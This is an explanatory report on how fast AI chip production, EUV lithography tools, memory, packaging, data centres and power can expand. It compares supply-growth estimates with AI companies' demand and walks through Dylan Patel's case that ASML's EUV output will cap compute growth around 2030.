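# How Fast Chip Factories, Data Centres and Robot Production Can Expand, and Whether They Can Keep Pace with AI Demand

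## What has to be built, and how its growth is measured

Artificial intelligence depends on a large and growing amount of physical equipment. Developers train and run their models on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Thousands of these chips work together in a data centre, which needs its own power supply. Only a few companies know how to run the factories, called fabs, that make the chips. Robots may also be needed if AI systems come to do physical work as well as office work.

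By the end of 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and buyers still want more than the makers can deliver. Whether the makers can catch up will affect how quickly AI improves and spreads, because computing power is a main input to both.

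### One chip, from order to use

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, but most chip designers have no fab of their own and send their designs to a manufacturer.

Chip manufacturers print the finest patterns with EUV tools, which weigh about 165 tons each and use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them, and delivery takes more than a year from the order, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

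The tool sits in a nearly dust-free room in a fab and works on wafers, the silicon discs that each carry many chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, or three to five years in all. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two to four years for construction, and sometimes longer.

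An AI processor needs fast memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Their new fabs also take years to come into use.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Packaging held back AI chip production in 2023, but by May 2026 CNAS cited analysts at SemiAnalysis who called it "tight but easing". Two to three years of investment therefore seems to have relieved most of the shortage.

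Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta install the finished chips in servers, along with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Server assembly doesn't need a clean room like a fab's, and new assembly lines usually open sooner than new fabs.

The servers go into data centres. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, build most of the big ones, along with specialised cloud firms such as CoreWeave. AI developers rent much of the space, and cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A large new site commonly takes a year or two to build, but extensions can be much faster. Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Musk's company SpaceXAI, grew from about 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

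The last requirement is electricity, which depends on utilities, power-plant owners and the makers of turbines and transformers. A new power plant or a large grid connection often takes several years, so some developers install generators on site. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025, AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

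A single chip should pass through all this in four to nine months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes 12 weeks between the use of a logic wafer and the sale of the chip, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows another half to two quarters before a sold chip is running. Adding the capacity to make more chips takes several times as long, so spending today does little for supply today. TrendForce reported that Wei expected TSMC's 2026 capital expenditure (capex, spending on buildings and machines) to contribute little to output in 2026 and only marginally in 2027.

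The steps also have to grow together. Suppose fabs can make processors for 10 million AI chips a year, memory makers can supply enough for 8 million, and packaging lines can handle 9 million. Output is 8 million, and a new processor fab would not raise it until there is more memory. According to CNAS, the bottleneck moved from packaging in 2023 to power for data centres in 2024 and 2025, and then to the chips themselves in 2026.

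### Four units that do not grow at the same rate

People measure this equipment in chips, computing power, electrical power and money. These measures are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to large errors.

Chips vary too much in computing power for a simple count to measure growth well. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a total of roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, for the quarter.

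Supply figures in H100-equivalents can understate how much more work the world's AI chips are able to do. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from the 8-bit operations per second on a chip's specification sheet, but a chip's performance in answering users' requests also depends on how fast it can move data through memory. In one year, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while their computing power grew only 2.6 times.

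Data centre builders usually quote capacity in electrical power, and how much computing that power supports depends on the chips. By the power figures in Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of computing equipment holds about 690,000 H100s, or about 480,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which amount to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is uncertain partly because outsiders cannot be sure whether the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads.

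Money is the easiest of the four to misread. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips made for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025 cost about $53 billion. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. The second figure is larger partly because of growth in demand, but also because it includes the chip designers' profit margins, servers, buildings, power equipment and some spending unrelated to AI.

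### Stock, flow and doubling time

The stock is all the capacity that exists at a given moment, and the flow is the capacity added in a given period. For example, an industry might start from nothing and add 4 units in its first year, 10 in its second and 25 in its third.

| Year | Added that year (flow) | Total at year's end (stock) | Growth of flow | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
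| 2 | 10 | 14 | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 3 | 25 | 39 | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |

The flow multiplies by 2.5 every year. The stock grows faster at first, then settles towards the same rate. A fourth year with 62.5 new units would multiply the stock by 2.6. If the factories stopped expanding and made another 25 units instead, the flow would not grow, but the stock would still rise by 64%, from 39 to 64. An AI company could therefore keep adding computing power for years after the chip industry stopped growing.

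Most of the stock is also very young. Years two and three supplied 35 of the 39 units. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* points out that the last two years of shipments would likewise make up a large majority of the real chip stock, even if no chip ever wore out. A full account also subtracts the chips that go out of use. Leading designs have stayed in use for training the most advanced models for a median of 3.9 years after release, and longer for less demanding work.

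Fabs have a stock of tools that determines the flow of wafers, which adds to the stock of chips. ASML (2026) plans to raise its capacity to build EUV tools by 30% for 2027. This would increase the flow of new tools by 30%, but the percentage increase in what fabs can print depends on how many tools they already have.

Doubling time is a convenient way to compare growth rates. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then after t months it has multiplied by g^(t/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives

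doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 2.5 times a year means doubling about every 9 months. Growth of 30% a year (g = 1.3) means doubling about every 32 months. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, so a doubling time describes the period someone measured and is a forecast only for people who expect the same rate to continue.

### Spending and price-performance

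The computing power that buyers add in a year equals their spending on chips times price-performance, the computing power each dollar buys. Their growth factors therefore multiply too. If spending rises 70% and price-performance rises 30%, buyers add 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times as much computing power as the year before. Adding the percentages would give only 2.0 times, because it ignores that the extra spending also buys more computing power per dollar.

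The computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year, even as individual chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, six times as much as the P100 had in 2016, and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. At 32% a year, spending has to grow about 1.9-fold annually to keep the flow of computing power growing 2.5-fold. If spending stayed flat, the flow would still double every two and a half years. So most of the recent growth has to come from higher spending, and whether that can continue is a separate question from whether engineers can keep improving the chips.

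Electricity demand tracks spending on AI chips more closely than it tracks computing power. Epoch AI finds that the watts drawn per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computing power per watt has improved about as fast as computing power per dollar. In the example above, the power needed for each year's new chips would therefore grow by about 70% rather than 120%.

The split between spending and price-performance is an accounting one, and a shortage can distort it. When scarcity raises the price of a chip, spending rises and price-performance falls even if the number of chips stays the same. Timing also makes the split less accurate. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that only part of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure pays for computing that comes online the same year, while much of the rest prepares for later years.

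### What "keeping pace" could mean

Demand for AI chips is the quantity buyers would take at a given price, and they would take fewer at twice the price. A shortage could therefore end quickly, without any more chips, if sellers raised prices enough. So no single test can show whether supply is keeping pace, and we have to look at how sellers deal with the buyers they cannot serve.

Some sellers keep their prices roughly stable and make customers wait. ASML warned in October 2026 that its planned supply of machines would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026). TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more manufacturing capacity. In other markets, prices rise. Some types of standard computer memory rose by more than 600% in 2025, and by spring 2026 an H100 cost more to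 rent than it had several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper as they age. AI companies also ration what their customers can use. Anthropic, for example, tightened usage limits at peak hours. CNAS documents all of these, and anyone who tracked only one of them would have missed much of the shortage.

Queues can also exaggerate demand. During the COVID-19 chip shortage, customers ordered the same chips twice to secure supply. Manufacturers expanded to match these orders and ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses. Wei has said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC now checks its customers' finances, data centre construction and power supply as well as their orders, and has sent teams to inspect sites in the United States, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a report for the South Korean outlet iNews24. After those checks,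 the company still said demand exceeded supply.

Even so, it is hard to predict how the gap will change. According to the same Korean report, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, which covers the same results for the Chinese outlet Yicai, 郑 (2026) reports Wei as saying that customers keep raising their requests and that he cannot judge whether the gap will widen or narrow. A closing gap is not always good news for builders, because it can close when buyers run out of money as well as when supply catches up.

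How fast the flow of computing power can grow is a separate question from whether buyers can get what they want at current prices. Since 2024, buyers mostly have not been able to, despite very fast growth.

### Robots, and four views of the limit

Robot production matters here because robots would let AI do physical work. An AI model can write software or design a chip, but it would need robots to pour concrete, lay cable or install machines in a fab. With enough capable robots, AI could help build more fabs, power plants and robots, so production could grow beyond the limits set by the supply of human workers. In the meantime, robots also compete for chips. Focus Taiwan reports that Elon Musk's planned Terafab would make chips for Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots as well as for cars and spacecraft.

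People who study the expansion disagree about what will hold it back, and their positions fall roughly into four views.

- Chip factories and the lithography tools inside them set the limit, because they take the longest to add and very few companies can supply them.
- Shortages get worked around, because high prices give buyers and engineers strong reasons to find substitutes, divert capacity from other products and get more out of existing plants.
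- Money runs out first, because AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and a faster build-out "would require dramatic economic changes", as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* argues.
- AI and robots will speed up building itself, so that the lead times and growth rates of past industries stop being a good guide.

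## How fast AI chip supply and demand have grown

Epoch AI's three main estimates of growth in AI computing power are 2.3, 3.3 and 2.5 times a year. All three can be right because they cover different years and chips, and the first tracks total computing power while the other two track the amount added in each period.

### Three estimates of supply

The oldest estimate covers only Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips grew by a factor of 2.3 a year between 2019 and the end of 2024, doubling about every 10 months. Nvidia reports its revenue from data centre products but not how many chips of each model it sells, so Epoch AI estimated the numbers from revenue. It assumed that 80% of the revenue came from AI chips and divided this among Nvidia's models, using their shares in a dataset of known computing clusters. It then divided each model's revenue by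 its estimated price to get the number of chips, and multiplied that by the model's speed to get their computing power. Finally, it allowed three months for installation and subtracted chips as they failed, after five years on average.

The 90% confidence interval, the range that should contain the true figure nine times in ten, is 2.2 to 2.5. It is narrow because it reflects only the choice of clusters in the dataset, not uncertainty about prices and lifespans. But growth was still 2.3 times a year when Epoch AI assumed an average lifespan of three or nine years instead of five, and different assumptions about falling prices raised it to 2.4 at most.

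Growth has varied widely around this average. In Epoch AI's data, the stock grew by a factor of about 1.7 in 2023 and 2.7 in 2024. Growth was slower in 2023, even though sales took off that year, because the first H100s joined a much larger stock of older chips and many H100s sold in late 2023 only came into use the next year.

In January 2026 Epoch AI published a second estimate, which added chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means doubling every 7 months (6 to 8). This is the growth rate of the computing power sold each quarter, although Epoch AI presented it as growth in total capacity.

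The early data are also incomplete, because figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. In their first quarter, these companies supplied about 25% of all the computing power in the dataset, so adding them makes growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal, but a jump of that size could add up to a few tenths to the annual rate.

The third estimate comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (October 2026). It estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

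The second and third estimates are consistent. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply to 37.5-fold growth, or about 3.3-fold a year over three years. Because the 3.3 average includes an exceptional year, 2.5 is the better starting point for a forecast.

All these figures rest on estimates of how many chips each company sold, and most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two. Growth rates are more certain than totals, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. But revisions to recent quarters do change growth rates, and some have been large. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a January 2026 update raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, mainly because Epoch AI now thought Google had moved to newer models sooner. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2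 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after considering figures from Amazon.

### Does GPU production double every year?

Whether GPU production roughly doubles each year, as people often say, depends on what they count. The table adds up Nvidia's sales in three quarters, using the dataset Epoch AI published in January 2026.

| Nvidia AI chips sold | Q3 2023 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Average growth per year |
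|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 0.40 million | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 1.6 times |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 0.34 million | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.6 times |
| Maximum power draw of the chips | 0.25 GW | 0.66 GW | 1.27 GW | 2.2 times |
| Cost to buyers | $9.2 billion | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 2.1 times |

Cost and electrical power roughly doubled each year. Computing power grew faster, and the number of chips grew more slowly. In the second year Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips, but they had 2.9 times as much computing power because the company was replacing the Hopper generation (the H100 and its variants) with Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

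Even the number of chips sold depends on what counts as a chip. A Blackwell chip consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that he was counting dies, so the number of packages was 3 million. If we count dies in the table too, Nvidia sold about 1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. That is 1.8 times as many as a year earlier, and over the two years sales grew by an average factor of 2.2 a year.

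So "doubling every year" describes the growth in dies, watts and dollars fairly well, but it understates the growth of computing power. Over four years, doubling gives 16 times as much, while growth of 2.5 times a year gives 39 times as much.

The cost figures in the table are rough because they use one fixed price for each chip model. Nvidia's accounts show its actual revenue from AI computing, which rose from $11.3 billion in the financial year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year (3.4 times as much) and $102.3 billion the year after (2.6 times as much). It earned $111.0 billion in the following nine months. Growth in Nvidia's AI sales has since settled at around 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. If computing power per dollar keeps improving at its usual rate, the computing power Nvidia sells each year would grow by a factor of about 2.2 annually, a little below the 2.5 that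 Epoch AI measured for all chip designers combined.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, covering an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI reported that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months.

### Is growth slowing?

Growth has clearly slowed since 2023. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs Epoch AI found are not statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation between quarters could have produced them.

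The signs of a slowdown may also come from a lull between chip generations. Chips in a new generation are much more powerful, so the total computing power sold jumps when they arrive. Between generations, that total grows only if makers sell more chips. In the same dataset, the computing power of Nvidia's quarterly sales doubled between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, as Blackwell came in, then rose by only 40% in the next six months. Those six months alone would look like a sharp slowdown, but they are weak evidence about the longer trend.

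Nvidia may have been in another such lull in 2026. By the end of 2025 it had sold about 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips, the main versions of Blackwell. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that these chips make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia has started shipping the next generation, Rubin, but recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

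Google's TPUs have gone through a similar change. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Broadcom's quarterly shipments barely grew, from about 780,000 to 800,000, but the computing power of those chips rose 2.5 times, from about 0.8 million to 2 million H100-equivalents. Shipments rose 65% from the second quarter of 2026, when they were about 485,000, but much of that increase was probably a recovery from a dip. This is uncertain because the 2025 shipment figure comes from Epoch AI's January dataset and the 800,000 figure from a different version of its estimates.

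Broadcom forecast that its AI chip revenue would grow faster in the following quarter, reaching $21.7 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That figure includes chips for customers other than Google. Broadcom has also begun shipping a newer TPU, the 8i, in volume, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

The evidence for a slowdown after 2024 is weak. The first few quarters of Rubin sales will be a better test. If growth stays well below 2.5x a year once Rubin is selling in large numbers, a lull between chip generations will no longer explain the slowdown.

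### What AI companies use and spend

Demand is harder to measure than supply, because nobody publishes the orders that chipmakers couldn't fill. The closest substitute is how much the leading AI companies use and spend.

OpenAI is the only one of them to have disclosed several years of its capacity, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its computing power grew faster than that because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.7 million, about 17 times as much in two years.

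OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of electrical capacity in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, OpenAI's capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, slightly more slowly than before.

Outsiders know less about how much computing power the other AI developers have. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The figure for DeepMind could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

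Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026.

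These figures suggest that the two companies' demand is growing faster than chip sales, which are growing 2.5-fold a year. This is possible for now because the companies are taking a larger share of the world's chips. But spending is an imperfect measure of demand, because it leaves out what a company wanted and couldn't get, and higher prices inflate it. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025, and that the price may include a large premium.

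### What rental prices show

Rental prices are a more direct sign of scarcity because they show what buyers will pay for an hour on an existing chip. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

In a normal year, new chips offer 30% more computing power per dollar, so the owner of an old chip would have to cut the rent by roughly 23% to compete. Instead, rents across the whole market rose 30% within five months. Part of that rise could come from customers moving to newer, more expensive chips, but rents for the ageing H100 rose too, so the mix of chips can't be the whole explanation.

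The higher prices for ageing chips are stronger evidence of a shortage than the growth in spending. If supply had kept up with demand at the old prices, owners would have had trouble charging more. The price increase does not show how large the shortage was, because that depends on how many buyers give up when prices rise.

### Why the capacity to run agents grew faster

H100-equivalents are a good measure of capacity for training models. They work less well for inference (running finished models for users) and least well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software.

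In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs models. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. Li found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, as already mentioned, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

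The reason lies in how a model produces an answer. It first processes the whole input at once, and the time this takes depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results for all the text so far, known as the KV cache. Chips can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so Epoch AI uses the approximation

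time needed = the longer of calculation time and data transfer time

Suppose a rack of 72 GB200 chips runs a model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver at most 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the parameters once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. If the rack is serving 500 users who have each supplied 8,000 tokens of text, their stored results add about 140 gigabytes, and each step takes at least 1.1 milliseconds. If each user has supplied 128,000 tokens, the stored results come to about 2,200 gigabytes, and the minimum rises to 4.8 milliseconds. Memory speed sets these minimum times, so faster processors wouldn't shorten them.

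Agents often work with texts this long. Requests to coding agents average around 25,000 tokens, and a session can grow to several hundred thousand because the agent keeps adding files, test results and its own earlier work.

H100-equivalents leave out some improvements that matter for inference. Epoch AI's dataset counts Nvidia's B200 and B300 as the same amount of computing power. But a rack of the newer GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, against 13.4 for the GB200, so it can store results for more users at once. It also does 50% more 4-bit calculations per second, which many models can use for part of their work. When Nvidia's customers switched from the GB200 to the GB300, inference capacity therefore grew by more than a count based on 8-bit calculations shows.

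### Has inference supply kept up?

Supply for agents has therefore grown much faster than the headline figure of 2.5 times a year, but use has grown faster still. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes was growing around 10 times a year in May 2026, and that an outside estimate for all providers showed about the same growth.

The available chips produced all of those tokens, so the difference between 10 and 4.6 does not indicate a shortage. Output can grow faster than chip capacity if companies use smaller models, write more efficient software or devote more of their chips to inference. Epoch AI thinks smaller and more efficient models arguably made the growth possible. The token counts also combine search summaries that need little computing power with coding work that needs much more, and they don't measure how much more people would have used without limits.

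Epoch AI also compared the levels of supply and demand. It estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, running a single trillion-parameter model, could produce about 20 billion tokens of output a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input. It estimated that demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as people at Meta and Apple do. On these figures, there were easily enough chips for short requests, but there might not have been enough for long ones.

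That estimate is rough, and capacity has grown since, but it suggests that any shortage will appear first in long agent tasks, where memory improvements also help most. These improvements help less with training new models, so 2.6 remains the more relevant figure for training. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research, including training. For a company like that, useful supply probably grew by a factor of between 2.6 and 4.6 a year.

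## The view that chip factories and lithography tools set the limit

Higher spending only buys more chips if there are enough factories and machines to make them. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel argued that these will run short. He said that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to expand only as fast as ASML can build EUV tools.

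SemiAnalysis, Patel's company, sells data on fabs, tools and data centres. It benefits when customers think the supply chain will decide who wins in AI, and outsiders can't check all its figures. But anyone can redo the arithmetic and see which figures affect the result most.

### Why the limit would move to the chip industry

The argument starts from lead times. Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and as little as eight months at Amazon, while a fab takes two to three years. When packaging and then power ran short, companies could expand both fairly quickly because packaging and power are much simpler than chipmaking. Over five years, a shortage of fabs or EUV tools should therefore outlast other shortages.

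Until recently, phones and PCs used most of the world's advanced chips, so manufacturers could move some of that capacity to AI without building anything new. Patel thinks this option is nearly exhausted, because Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

### From one gigawatt to 3.5 machines

To print one layer of a chip, the manufacturer first coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography tool then projects a pattern onto the wafer from a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines etch, coat and clean the wafer before the next layer. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography. About 20 of these need an EUV tool, and each counts as one EUV pass. Older tools can handle the rest.

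Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips needs

- 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic
- 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic
- 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory chip that goes into HBM.

The 3-nanometre wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes. Patel estimates a total of roughly 2 million passes for all the wafers. If the 5-nanometre wafers also take about 20 passes each, they account for 0.12 million, which leaves between four and five passes for each memory wafer.

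An EUV tool handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

passes per tool per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

tools per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. The tools are busy for a year, and the next year they can make the chips for another gigawatt.

EUV tools cost little compared with the data centres that depend on them. Patel prices 3.5 tools at about $1.2 billion and the gigawatt of data-centre capacity they support at about $50 billion. Heise's *Lithography systems* prices a standard EUV tool at €170–200 million, below Patel's $300–400 million, which makes the gap wider. Buyers can therefore afford the tools, so any shortage would have another cause.

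### The ceiling in 2030

Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV tools already in use. ASML could make about 70 a year at the time of the interview, and Patel expected it to make 80 in 2027 and around 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 tools by the end of the decade. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, those tools could make enough chips each year for 200 gigawatts of new data centres.

This assumes that every tool is used for AI, which Patel says will not happen, and that tools get no faster. The table relaxes both assumptions.

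| Speed of the 700 tools | 25% serve AI | 50% serve AI | 75% serve AI | All serve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 wafers an hour | 50 GW a year | 100 GW | 150 GW | 200 GW |
| 43% faster | 72 GW | 143 GW | 215 GW | 287 GW |
| Twice as fast | 100 GW | 200 GW | 300 GW | 400 GW |

The middle row comes from ASML's plans. In April 2026 ASML said its current model processes 230 wafers an hour, and it expects to reach 330 by 2031, a 43% increase. Many older tools will still be running in 2030, so the whole fleet will improve that much only if their owners buy upgrades.

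TSMC's record suggests that output per tool could even double. Since 2019, the company has increased its number of EUV tools more than tenfold and the number of wafers it processes with them more than thirtyfold, according to 3DTested's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. Output per tool therefore roughly tripled in six years, a gain of 20% a year. Four more years at that rate would double it. But part of the gain came from reducing downtime, and if tools already run 90% of the time, there is little more to gain that way.

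Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, or 52 a year. That would take about 180 lithography tools, a quarter of the total. Patel calls this "very reasonable", because OpenAI might get about 25% of the Blackwell chips installed in 2026. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029, which would take another 350 tools. If Anthropic and Google each need as much as OpenAI, as Patel suggests, the four goals would total 256 gigawatts a year and take about 900 tools.

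Any one of the four goals is feasible, but together they exceed the ceiling by 28%, even if phones, PCs and other AI companies got no capacity. All four would fit if tools became twice as fast and about two thirds of them were used for AI.

The ceiling is also dated a little too early, because it counts tools that ASML will ship during 2030, which take many months to install. Only about 600 tools will be in place at the start of that year, enough for roughly 170 gigawatts.

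### What goes into an EUV tool

Nearly everything absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, including air and glass. The machine therefore works in a vacuum and directs the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Patel divides the machine into four main parts: the light source, the mirrors, a moving stage that carries the mask, and another that carries the wafer.

ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego. The source releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it so hot that it gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A collector mirror directs this light into the rest of the machine. A brighter source exposes each wafer faster. Klaus Hummler, who has led the engineering of ASML's recent light sources, credits better droplet generators, stronger lasers and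 improved collectors for the latest increase in power.

The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each tool by Patel's count. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers of material on a precisely curved surface, and a small flaw in the layers or the curve can ruin the image. Zeiss has to make around 1,260 mirrors a year for 70 tools, which is too few for ordinary mass production, and Patel calls the work "quite artisanal".

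The stages move the mask and the wafer in opposite directions while the light scans an area of 26 by 33 millimetres. They stop, shift to the next area and scan again, dozens of times per wafer. They accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. Errors from different parts add up, so each part's error usually has to be less than one nanometre.

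ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then puts it together and tests it again.

To double its output, ASML would need twice as many of all these parts, and few people know how to make them. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics. These same experts would have to train any newcomers while keeping production going. ASML also depends on many other suppliers. Its *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100, while Patel says there are over ten thousand, apparently including the suppliers' own suppliers.

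ASML's production can depend on a single supplier. ASML expects to stop building the D model, one of its older machines, around the end of 2026 because the type of Zeiss optics made for it will run out, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

All this makes it hard to believe that ASML could triple its output in a year, but it is less clear why output should level off near 100. ASML expects to ship over 50% more EUV tools in 2026 than in 2025, and in July its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company's further planned increases would fit into its existing clean rooms.

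### Why orders reach ASML late and reduced

Suppliers will only expand this quickly if they believe the demand is real. Patel thinks suppliers further from the AI companies believe it less. OpenAI and Anthropic know they need a certain amount, X. Nvidia builds "X - 1", and companies further down the supply chain do the same or even plan for half.

Small cuts at each step of the supply chain compound. Suppose each supplier plans for 10% less than its customer asks for. If AI companies want 100 extra units, Nvidia plans for 90, TSMC for 81, ASML for 73 and Zeiss for 66. The AI companies can then get at most 66.

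The suppliers have good reasons to be careful, because several chip booms have ended in a glut, including the one during the COVID-19 shortage. TSMC's caution also affects how it allocates its existing capacity. Patel says TSMC would rather give 3-nanometre capacity to Amazon's ordinary processors than to Amazon's Trainium chips, because it expects steadier growth from the processors.

News of rising AI demand also takes time to reach chip factories. Patel says Google suddenly asked TSMC for many more TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. Demand for Google's own AI products then jumped, and Google asked for even more, but TSMC had sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Nvidia had secured its share by committing earlier. Patel inferred this from order data and admits that it is partly guesswork.

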